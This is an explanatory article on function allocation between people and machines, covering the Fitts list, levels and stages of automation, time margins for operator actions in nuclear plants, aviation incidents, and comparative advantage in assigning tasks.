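# Dividing Work Between People and Machines, and Keeping the Human Able to Override

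## The rule, where it came from and the terms it uses

Function allocation is deciding which tasks in a system people do and which machines do. Designers of power stations, hospital equipment and office software all make such decisions, but researchers first studied them closely in aviation. Two tasks continue throughout an airline flight: lateral navigation (steering the aircraft along its route over the ground) and vertical navigation (managing the climb, cruise and descent). Inagaki (2003) describes the usual division of these tasks in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on how control passes between people and machines. The pilots do both during takeoff. During the climb they may keep steering and leave vertical navigation to the automation. In cruise they often hand over both tasks, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft on the route they have entered while they talk to air traffic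 control, check fuel and weather, and watch the instruments. During the descent they may take back either task.

On most airliners, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel or sidestick, but flying by hand afterward can be much harder. Inagaki describes a crew flying north who have already set up the computer for an automatic landing on Runway 01. The air traffic controller then tells them that, because of a very strong south wind, they must use Runway 19, which is the same strip from the other end. They have to fly past the airport and come back over mountains, which adds at least ten minutes. Runway 19 also lacks the equipment that guides an automatic landing, so they disengage the autopilot and fly the approach themselves, under time pressure.

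A common rule for this kind of work is to divide it by relative strengths and keep a way for people to take over. People get the complex problems that have no pressing deadline, and machines get the time-consuming work. Cruise fits the rule well. The autopilot holds a heading for hours, while the captain chooses another airport in case of bad weather and can usually spend some minutes on the choice. The runway change fits badly, because the machine cannot do the job and the crew, as the reserve, gets a complex problem with a very pressing deadline. Taking over therefore tends to give people the urgent, complex problems that the division by strengths was meant to spare them.

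A person who performs a task is its controller, and a person who watches a machine perform it is a monitor. Pilots switch between the two jobs several times in a flight. An air traffic controller, despite the name, can be either. Monitoring can require reasoning as well as watching. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA paper on automated cockpits, gives the example of a pilot checking fuel. The aircraft is 100 miles from its destination at 200 miles an hour, so it has half an hour to fly. It burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons, but it has only 40 left. Each reading may look normal by itself, and the pilot finds the problem only by doing the arithmetic. Machines can also monitor. Wiener and Curry count cockpit alarms as automation of monitoring, and they point out that a designer can automate the flying, the monitoring, both or neither.

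An override cancels or replaces one decision or action of a machine. On some aircraft, for example, a pilot who finds an autopilot's maneuver unsatisfactory can add force on the controls while the autopilot keeps flying. In a takeover, a person assumes the machine's whole task, as the crew bound for Runway 19 did. A pilot needs a reason to think one action is wrong in order to override it, but taking over requires knowing the aircraft's speed, height, position and settings, and having the skill to continue from there.

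An allocation is static if the designer fixes it in advance and dynamic if it shifts during operation. Inagaki uses the two navigation tasks to show why a cockpit needs a dynamic allocation. A static one would give the designer four options, none of them practical: for the entire flight, the pilots do both tasks, the machine does both, the pilots do the first and the machine the second, or the reverse.

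### The 1951 report and its list

The classic statement of the idea of dividing work by strengths is a research plan for air traffic control. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the plan and wrote it with nine other psychologists for the Air Navigation Development Board, the US body responsible for developing new equipment in the field. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, proposed nine research objectives, on subjects such as displays, voice communication and the testing of whole systems. They put the relative abilities of people and machines first. They reasoned that an agency that decides to develop a machine for some operation has usually already decided that a machine can do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person, and in 1951 it had few rules for making that decision.

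Their eleven statements, six in favor of people and five in favor of machines, take up a few lines near the end of a chapter. According to the list, people are better at detecting very small amounts of light or sound, recognizing patterns in what they see and hear, and improvising and using flexible procedures. They are also better at storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right moment, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle), and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Later writers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines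 are better at".

Fitts and colleagues admitted that the evidence behind the statements was uneven, with fairly complete information on some points and little more than informed opinion on others. They cited the flare of a match, visible 15 miles away on a dark night, to show how sensitive the eye is. They used measurements made in flight to show how slowly people respond. Experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them the instrument panel and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. Fitts and colleagues had no measurements for judgment, but they argued that an experienced air traffic controller who meets a new kind of emergency draws on similar ones he has seen or merely heard about, and that nobody had yet built a machine with that ability.

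The list only partly supports the two-part rule. It assigns routine work to the machine and judgment to the person, much as the rule does. But of its eleven statements, only the one on quick response to signals concerns deadlines, and none concerns how long a piece of work takes.

Fitts and colleagues also limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and added that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build in the future. They left out cost, though they supposed that for any fixed budget there was probably one best combination of people and equipment. Some of their caution proved justified. By the time de Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the list against its many critics in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, computers could reason inductively through machine learning. Fitts himself had written in 1962 that he had fallen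 into a trap by trying to make a list at all.

The 1951 group saw human flexibility as a reason to keep people in the system, ready to take over, but also saw a serious difficulty in relying on them. A well-trained operator can usually adapt to a sudden equipment failure or to a problem that no designer foresaw. People might even cope better with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters where, in the opinion of informed people, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that this held in general, but did not want to discard the idea.

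The group described four possible arrangements for a future system: full automation with no operators, automation with people as monitors, semi-automatic machinery with people performing certain critical functions, and people in primary control with machines to analyze, transmit and display the data. They argued against using people as monitors. A monitor has to be ready to take over in an emergency, and nobody can make intelligent decisions then without an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The monitor must therefore stay alert and informed the whole time. But people who are inactive for long periods become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep, as the group noted, citing work by Mackworth from 1949 and 1950. They concluded that monitoring is one of the worst jobs to give a person who has to stay alert. They advised "great caution" before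 assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They also noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may gradually lose some skill at flying by hand.

They proposed reversing the arrangement. Human tasks should keep people active and be interesting in themselves, and machines should monitor people. For example, equipment should prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They observed that the railroads had long ago made people responsible for moving the traffic and automatic machinery primarily responsible for watching for collisions.

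The group treated all this as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. They recommended testing it in various workplaces and suggested surveys of power plants and military lookout posts, where people already worked as monitors. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in his foreword that readers might well question the view that people are extremely poor monitors. Designers continued to use people as monitors. More than thirty years after the report, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach.

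### Levels and stages of automation

The four arrangements of 1951 formed a rough scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank drew up a finer one with ten levels of automation. A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without a person's action or consent. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, informs them only on request at level 8, and determines whether to inform them at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

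The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in designing an override because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. The machine stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so inattention that would only have caused a delay can now let a mistake through. From level 7 on, the person cannot veto an action beforehand and can at best correct it afterward.

A single number can mislead, though, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer chooses a level of automation for each stage.

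The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners shows why the stages need separate treatment. The system detects that another aircraft is on a collision course, works out an escape maneuver and announces it ("climb, climb, climb"). In the version Inagaki describes, it cannot move the controls. The pilots should begin the maneuver within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, which it occasionally is. The machine handles the information and proposes a decision, and the pilots act. An autopilot in cruise nearly reverses this division, since the pilots choose the route and the machine steers.

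Automating the information stages can affect an override as much as automating the action. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft's systems may detect the fire but delay the alarm bell. According to Inagaki, the bell typically stays silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or until 25 seconds have passed since it reached takeoff decision speed. Designers have good reasons for sparing the crew an alarm at that moment, but during the delay the pilots don't know about the fire and so cannot act on it.

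Leaving the action to people has risks too. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its ground proximity warning sounded. The pilots immediately began to pull up, but they failed to stow the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that stowed the brakes automatically when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at once. This argument rests on one accident and a judgment about what might have happened, but it is a fair objection to any blanket rule that machines may advise but must never act.

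### Wiener, Curry and Rouse

By the late 1970s, microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of the tasks that pilots still did by hand, and a fairly small group of researchers began asking which ones to automate. Sheridan chaired the National Research Council's *Workshop on Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, which dealt with the work of people who direct and watch automatic systems. Renwick Curry and William Rouse were both members.

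Curry worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. His 1980 co-author, Earl Wiener, was a professor at the University of Miami and a visiting scientist at Ames. In their paper, they analyzed accidents and incidents and offered design guidelines, but they ran no experiment with autopilots. They argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit task but whether they should. They dismissed statements of the form "man can do these things better" as clichés from the early days of the field.

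Wiener and Curry also remarked that papers on the subject almost always opened with the same rule, that automatic devices would handle moment-to-moment control while a person kept watch and took over when necessary. The papers then admitted, just as routinely, that people are not very good at keeping watch. Wiener and Curry did not dispute either statement, but they doubted the conclusion many designers drew, that more automation would eliminate human error.

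Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois and later at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did much to develop dynamic allocation. In his account, which Inagaki quotes, the idea came out of a 1974 Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists of who does what better did not help with this, and Rouse began to ask why a task should belong only to the person or only to the machine when either could often do it acceptably. Rouse, Chu and colleagues took the work further in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a 1976 progress report to NASA that includes a chapter on computer aid that adapts to the situation.

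Rouse later sorted the older methods of allocation into three kinds. Under comparison allocation, each task goes to whichever party does it better, as in the Fitts list. Under leftover allocation, the designer automates everything that technology allows and gives people what remains. Under economic allocation, a task goes to a person wherever hiring one costs less than automating. Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic methods ignore human characteristics, so operators may not even be sure which functions are their responsibility. Rouse's categories are useful for assessing a finished design, because a design that appears on paper to follow the two-part rule may still have come from one of these methods.

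Rouse's 1981 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, "Human-Computer Interaction in the Control of Dynamic Systems", addresses many of the same issues as the rule. It discusses how to allocate tasks between person and computer and reviews mathematical models of human performance, with aircraft operations as the main design example. The two-part rule is best read as a summary of practice in the field, and its wording should not be attributed to Rouse or to Wiener and Curry.

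## Sorting the work by deadline, length and difficulty

To apply the two-part rule, a designer breaks the job into tasks and records three things about each: how soon someone must act, how much working time the task takes, and how hard it is to specify. A task is easy to specify if an engineer can write down in advance the right action for every likely situation. Such a task may still be hard for a person. Recalculating an aircraft's remaining fuel every few seconds would exhaust a pilot, but the program for it is a few lines long. A captain may need only a few minutes to choose between two airports in bad weather, though a complete rule for that choice would be very hard to write.

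Seven tasks come out roughly like this:

| Task | Time before it is too late | Working time it takes up | Difficulty of specifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping an aircraft's side-to-side swing | Too short for most people to react | The whole flight | Low |
| Holding a heading in cruise | Seconds to minutes | Hours | Low |
| Firing a car's airbag | Milliseconds | An instant | Low |
| Stopping a crane when an alarm sounds | Seconds | Seconds | Low |
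| Choosing another airport in bad weather | Usually many minutes | Minutes | High |
| Diagnosing a reactor fault | Minutes to hours | Minutes | High |
| Deciding whether to abandon a takeoff | A second or two | A second or two | High |

Time-consuming work and time-critical work both tend to go to machines, but for different reasons. A pilot can hold a heading perfectly well, but the task is time-consuming because it requires hours of small, dull corrections. Firing an airbag takes almost no time, but it is so time-critical that no person could react fast enough to do it. Some tasks are both, such as damping the swing of an aircraft, which requires quick corrections for the whole flight.

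People can override a machine only if they have time to step in. A pilot can take back control of the heading at almost any moment, though doing so takes some attention. Nobody can override an airbag during a collision, so people can control it only beforehand, through its design and testing, or afterward, by studying what it did. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) groups airbags with anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for human intervention. He argues that because their failures are so serious, such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once they are in wide use.

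### Fast inner loops and slow outer ones

In a continuous process, deadlines depend on how often each part needs correcting. Wiener and Curry describe a scheme from a 1976 paper by Johannsen in which control loops sit one inside another. A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting it. The scheme assigns the innermost loops, which need the most frequent corrections, to machines, and assigns people to loops further out, where corrections are less frequent.

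On an airliner, the innermost control loop is yaw damping, which prevents a "Dutch roll", a repeated swinging and rolling from side to side. The corrections are usually needed too quickly for a pilot to make, so a built-in device makes them and the crew does not adjust it. The next loop out is moment-to-moment steering, which the autopilot usually handles in cruise. Wiener and Curry say that using the autopilot in the more critical parts of the flight is largely a matter of personal style. The next loop is navigation, in which an occasional change of heading or height gives the steering loop a new target. The outermost loop is flight planning, which includes changes made on the way, such as avoiding a storm or diverting to another airport.

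The final approach to a runway does not fit neatly into these layers. It is a kind of navigation, but it needs fairly quick corrections and allows little error. In 1980, designers disagreed about who should do it. Some wanted the pilot to keep flying with a head-up display, which shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight so that the runway comes into view behind it. Others thought a pilot's intervention could only introduce errors and wanted the machine to fly all the way to the runway. Some European airlines had settled on automatic landing, with the pilot monitoring it through a head-up display. Another exception was the flight director, an instrument that works out steering commands for the pilot to follow, so that the machine does some of the outer work while the pilot may do the inner work.

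Wiener and Curry predicted that the outermost decisions would always stay with pilots, even though engineers could automate many of them. Their reasons included complexity, the cost of developing and maintaining the software, legal liability and social pressure. They expected the equipment to gather information and present alternatives. For a diversion, it would compare airports by their present and forecast weather, landing aids, runway length, surrounding terrain, repair facilities and fuel prices, and the captain would choose. Better computers weaken the arguments from complexity and cost, but they have much less effect on liability and social pressure, which depend on who is held responsible for the decision.

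The scheme's weak point is that a rare decision can still be urgent. Wiener and Curry included critical in-flight events in the outermost loop because pilots make such decisions only occasionally, but an engine fire may happen once in a career and leave a few seconds to respond. A designer who sorts tasks by frequency and assumes the rare ones can be handled slowly will give people some of the most urgent work on the aircraft.

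### The time margin

Nuclear regulators define precisely what counts as "enough time" for an operator to act. A reactor's safety analysis has to show that the plant can survive a list of faults, such as a broken pipe. The analysis may count on (or "credit") an operator's action only if the operator has enough time to take it. Otherwise the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. The time margin is the time available for an action minus the time a person needs to notice, decide and act.

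Suppose a cooling pump stops and someone must start a spare within 30 minutes. The crew needs 5 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to diagnose it and 5 to start the spare, which leaves a margin of 10 minutes:

30 − (5 + 10 + 5) = 10

If the alarm sounds 10 minutes after the pump stops, the crew still needs 20 minutes and starts the spare at minute 30, with no margin left. If the alarm sounds after 12 minutes, the spare starts 2 minutes too late. A designer who timed the crew only from the alarm onward would record 20 minutes in both cases and miss the delay. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* usefully lists the delay before the signal separately from the total time window, the response time and the time needed to carry out the action. The same calculation applies, in seconds rather than minutes, to a driver who has to take back control of a car.

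Whether 10 minutes is a comfortable margin depends on how much the other numbers vary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this for fires in a reference guide for its staff, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2007). The guide covers actions outside the main control room, such as opening a valve by hand, and distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes in time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeatedly complete it in time under varying conditions.

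The plant has at least one randomly selected crew demonstrate the action, and the analysis must then add time for whatever the demonstration left out. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a handwheel may be stiff, smoke and noise may slow people down, and fire hoses may block the way. Some people also work less comfortably than others in breathing apparatus. In the pump example, the margin would disappear if diagnosis took 20 minutes instead of 10.

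### How many minutes to allow

The main American standard on the subject, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has given designers a basis for deciding whether an operator may perform an action or a machine must, according to the scope of an earlier edition reproduced by GlobalSpec. The 1994 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set its times according to how rare the fault is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the figures, which rest on simulator measurements:

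| Expected frequency of the fault | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 | 1, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 |
| Less often, but at least once in 100 | 10 | 3, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 |
| Rarer still | 20 | 5, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 |

Rarer faults get more time, which makes sense if crews have had less practice recognizing them. By these figures, the pump example passes in all three classes if the alarm is immediate. If the alarm comes 10 minutes late, the rarest class needs 36 minutes and fails.

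The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a blunter rule. Under its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and the plant should need no human action during that time. The pump example fails this test. The crew may be ready after 15 minutes, but the analysis normally cannot assume that they begin the action before minute 30, so the spare pump would start at minute 35. The designer would have to automate the spare pump's start or give a strong justification for relying on the crew.

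ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers install automatic systems with enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to keep the plant safe without human help. It is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Operators may still act early to help a safety system, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the plant needs it.

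The rule allows exceptions. ONR accepts that the analysis might credit a crane driver with acting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control of the load, can recognize the few possible faults and always responds by stopping. The example supports recording deadline and difficulty separately, since a short deadline is much less of a problem when the person has nothing to work out.

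Regulators also measure the period from different moments. ONR measures it from when the plant alerts the operators. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, which uses the same 30 minutes for reactors, measures it from the fault itself, so a 10-minute delay in the alarm would leave operators 20 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives, as examples of what an analysis might assume, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant.

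Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, argue that assuming operators take 30 minutes to act can be far too cautious. They examine a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor system. The analysis for an American reference plant assumes operators act after 10 minutes, while the analyses for Korean plants based on that design assume 30. The 1994 standard would give 7 or 14, depending on how often one expects such a break. The comparison shows how much these numbers depend on convention. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated consequences worse and the plant's safety margin appear smaller. KEPCO E&C would benefit from a shorter time, and Lee and colleagues concede that someone would have to verify that the standard suits operating Korean plants.

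The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once considered requiring more automation. In a 1982 assessment in the NRC's *Item B-17*, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000. On those figures, automation is 100 times more reliable than an operator early in an emergency but only 10 times more reliable later, which supports automating the urgent actions first. But the figures were assumptions, and the staff thought a more careful analysis could shift their estimate of the benefit relative to the cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 with no new requirements, judging that better training, simulators matched to each plant, improved emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety examinations had dealt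 with the concern.

The rules are still changing. The current American standard, reaffirmed in October 2024, is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers how to calculate, validate and track the times. The NRC's fire guide remains on its website, and at least one plant has used it, in *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, a review that includes estimates of how quickly smoke detectors respond. But a 2025 executive order calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

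The UK's ONR is replacing the principles behind its 30-minute guide. Under the draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), designers should still minimize the need for people to act at short notice. They should also allow for the time and information people need to understand the situation before taking over from a machine. Comments closed on September 18, and ONR aimed to publish the final version in December, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026).

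### Tasks that are both urgent and complex

Some tasks are too urgent for people and too hard to specify for machines, so the rule would assign them to neither. Defensive weapons, for example, have little time to tell friend from enemy, and that distinction is hard to specify. Shneiderman lists these weapons among the systems that must act too fast for a person, but he also cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, as a disaster of excessive autonomy.

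A Texas International DC-9 crew faced such a task while taking off from Denver. At about 150 knots, as the pilots were due to raise the nose, the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The airspeed and nose angle looked normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before. But if the warning was real, the aircraft might not fly. They braked and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers, and the warning turned out to be false. Wiener and Curry point out that automating the decision would have left it to "some distant software designer", who would have had plenty of time but no knowledge of that particular takeoff.

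A designer can sometimes split such a task by automating a simple holding action that buys time for the complex part. Automatic cooling in a reactor, for example, keeps the plant safe while the operators work out what has happened. Systems that pull an aircraft away from the ground do something similar in a few seconds. The holding action has to be easy to specify and safe even when the machine is wrong. Stopping usually works for a crane but is impossible for an aircraft in flight.

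A holding action can also start when nothing is wrong. Some twin-engine propeller aircraft have a device that detects a loss of engine power during takeoff and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly to keep the crew from hurriedly shutting down the wrong engine. On a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose in the device's sensing mechanism triggered it on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people on board. The device had automated the quick step, but the crew still had very little time to work out which engine to secure. In such a case a designer would have to make that decision easier too, for instance by showing clearly which engine the device had acted on.

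Another approach is to make the decision in advance. The NRC guide calls some responses to a fire "preventive". The procedure requires the crew to take these actions as soon as they have detected and located the fire, without diagnosing further or waiting for equipment to fail. If the crew in the pump example could skip the 10 minutes of diagnosis, their margin would double to 20 minutes, but they would sometimes take actions that turned out to be unnecessary.

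A decision made in advance can cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Airline crews calculate a decision speed before each takeoff. Above it they normally continue even if an engine fails, because they may no longer have room to stop. Pilots raise the nose at or above that speed, so the usual rule for the crew at Denver was to continue. But the rule is meant for an aircraft that can fly, and the warning had put that in doubt.

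Designers may also be able to slow the process itself. ONR's draft principles recommend that nuclear chemical plants use reactions that absorb heat or change slowly compared with the response time of the equipment. They also recommend buildings that fail gradually and detectably, leaving time for repairs. Slowing a process has an advantage over a faster alarm or a better-trained crew because it gives everyone more time, including people dealing with a fault nobody predicted.

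A slow failure gives people time to respond only if they notice it. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 cruising over the Atlantic at 36,000 feet when its autopilot disengaged without any obvious sign. The aircraft went into a steep descending spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

### Signs of a bad sort

Bainbridge observed in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. If designers do not sort the work deliberately, the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers may have given little thought to supporting. This is Rouse's leftover allocation from the operator's point of view. Tasks are left over because they are hard to specify, and some are also urgent. Operators get them by default, after losing much of the routine work that kept them in practice.

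An assessor can ask why each task was given to a person. A good answer is that the captain has to weigh several conflicting aims and has ten minutes to do it. If the deadline is a few seconds away, it isn't enough to answer that nobody could write a rule for the machine to follow.

A growing number of alarms is another sign, since a person has to interpret each one. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. They attributed the increase partly to a habit of adding a device after each serious accident to warn of its cause. One fault can set off many alerts, some of them misleading, so adding alarms can make a fault take longer to diagnose.

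A person may also have enough time for each task separately but not for all of them together. The NRC guide rules out one such conflict by barring any operator whom the plant relies on to work valves during a fire from also serving on the fire brigade. A designer can find other conflicts by putting every human task on a single timeline and checking whether anyone is assigned two tasks in the same few minutes.

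If a crew cannot complete an action in time during a demonstration, the guide suggests finding a shorter route, storing the tools where the crew will use them or dividing the work among more people, then repeating the demonstration. If the action still takes too long, the plant should stop relying on it and protect the equipment another way, such as with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

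## Comparing what people and machines do better

Sorting the tasks shows which ones leave a person time to act. When either a person or a machine could do a task, the designer still has to find out which does it better, preferably by measuring both on the same cases. The comparison should cover speed, error rate, the severity of errors, and performance on unusual cases.

Speed and error rate need to be measured together. Wen (2011), in *Human-Automation Task Allocation in Lunar Landing*, repeats Fitts's 1962 point that people can work faster by being less precise, or more precisely by slowing down, while machines usually cannot. An error rate measured when people had plenty of time is therefore a poor guide to their performance under a deadline.

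Suppose an insurance office has 1,000 claims to check, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are unusual. A person takes 3 minutes to check each claim and costs $40 an hour. The machine's time costs almost nothing.

| | Ordinary claims | Unusual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error rate | 2% | 6% |
| Machine's error rate | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of one error | $50 | $2,000 |

On average, the machine makes 19.5 errors in the 1,000 claims and the person makes 22, so the machine's overall error rate is slightly lower. But the machine's errors cost $20,475 and the person's cost $6,950. With $2,000 in wages for 50 hours of work, the person's total is $8,950, still less than half the machine's. The cheapest arrangement, at $6,575 including wages, gives the machine the ordinary claims and the person the unusual ones.

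That arrangement works only if someone can tell which claims are unusual before anyone checks them. The error rates on unusual claims are the least certain in the table because there are so few of these claims. If a person gets 3 out of 50 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A designer who wants a fair comparison has to collect unusual claims on purpose.

Looking at the errors one by one also helps. A person's mistakes tend to have various causes, such as tiredness or a misread figure. A faulty program may repeat the same mistake on every similar claim, so the machine's ten errors on unusual claims could all have the same cause. Such a fault does more damage while nobody notices it, but one repair can remove it.

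The Fitts list can suggest what to expect before anyone takes measurements, but it contains no numbers, and most real tasks combine several of its items. Checking a claim, for example, involves arithmetic, remembering similar claims and noticing that a story sounds odd. Wen also objects that real tasks often do not fit a single type on the list. Critics in the 1980s added that the list ignores tasks that people and machines do equally well, or that neither does well.

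### Absolute and comparative advantage

Knowing how well people and machines do each task is not enough to decide how to divide the work. Suppose that in an hour a person can handle either 10 hard cases or 20 routine ones, and a machine can handle either 12 hard cases or 200 routine ones, with the same quality. The machine has an absolute advantage in both kinds of work because it can handle more of either in an hour. A designer who gave each task to whichever did it better would give the machine everything.

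But in the time the machine takes to do one hard case, it could finish 200 ÷ 12, or about 17, routine ones. The person could finish only 20 ÷ 10, or 2. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in hard cases, which means that the person gives up less other work than the machine does by taking them.

Suppose the office must finish 12 hard cases an hour and wants to do as many routine ones as possible. If the machine takes the hard cases, they take its whole hour, and the person does 20 routine cases. If the person does 10 of the hard cases, the machine needs only 10 minutes for the other 2 and can do about 167 routine cases in the remaining 50 minutes. The office finishes the same number of hard cases and more than eight times as many routine ones.

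Comparative advantage is a reason to give people the complex problems even if machines are better at them, but not a reason to let people correct the machine's answers. Their corrections will usually be improvements if they get the hard cases because they are more accurate, but may well make things worse if they get them only because the machine is busy.

The argument depends on machine time being scarce. Suppose 100 routine and 10 hard cases arrive each hour. One machine would need 80 minutes to do them all, 30 for the routine cases and 50 for the hard ones, so a person has to take at least 4 of the hard cases. A second machine raises the available machine time to 120 minutes an hour. The machines can then finish all the work without the person, and the time they spend on hard cases would otherwise be idle. Whether a person should still take hard cases then depends on accuracy, wages compared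 with the price of machine time, and other considerations such as legal responsibility and keeping people in practice.

Software is easy to copy, but running it takes computing power, which can be expensive. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of work inside the company, reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little or no help. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. At those prices it matters which work the agents do, but an office that needs an AI model for a few hundred letters a day can probably buy all the computing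 power it wants.

### The dispute over the list

Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 to comparing people with machines at all. The comparison requires engineers to describe human work in the terms used for machines, such as speed and precision. Once they have done that, they can generally build a machine that does the work better, so the comparison leads to designing people out of the system. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. He still accepted the facts in every existing version of the list as correct.

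Fitts had noticed the same difficulty a year earlier, and by then he considered his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, he wrote, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a device that did it as well or better. On this view, a function that only people can perform is one that psychologists do not yet understand, and the human half of the list will shrink as they learn more.

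Jordan and Fitts were right that the human half would shrink, but they did not anticipate how. They assumed that engineers must describe a task exactly before a machine can do it. With machine learning, engineers can train a model on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that pass a check, without writing down a rule. A task that is hard to specify therefore no longer has to go to a person. The difficulty still matters, because the machine's behavior in a new situation is harder to predict without a rule. Designers now also need to ask whether anyone can check the machine's answers.

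Jordan's alternative, that people and machines complement each other, is less helpful to a designer. An insurance office that accepts it still has to work out which claims to give the machine.

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued against the assumption that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Other researchers had already named this the "substitution myth". Dekker and Woods denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In their view, using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it, often unexpected ones. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and to work on making automated systems good "team players".

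In the insurance office, a person who used to see 50 unusual claims among 950 ordinary ones now sees only the unusual ones. With more time for each claim, the person's error rate may fall below the 6% measured earlier, or it may rise as the person gradually forgets what an ordinary claim looks like. The earlier measurements cannot show which will happen, so the office has to measure again once the new arrangement is running. Comparing people and machines is still necessary, but there is good reason to distrust a comparison made only once, before automation.

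De Winter and Dodou defended the list in 2011 as a scientific theory that explains the choices designers have already made, without claiming it was a method for making new ones. They judged it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with observed data, and argued that it did well on all six. In aircraft, cars and robots, machines mostly do the routine work, and people keep the diagnosis, planning and decisions. De Winter and Dodou also pointed out that the 1951 report had warned about several of automation's problems decades before critics began raising them.

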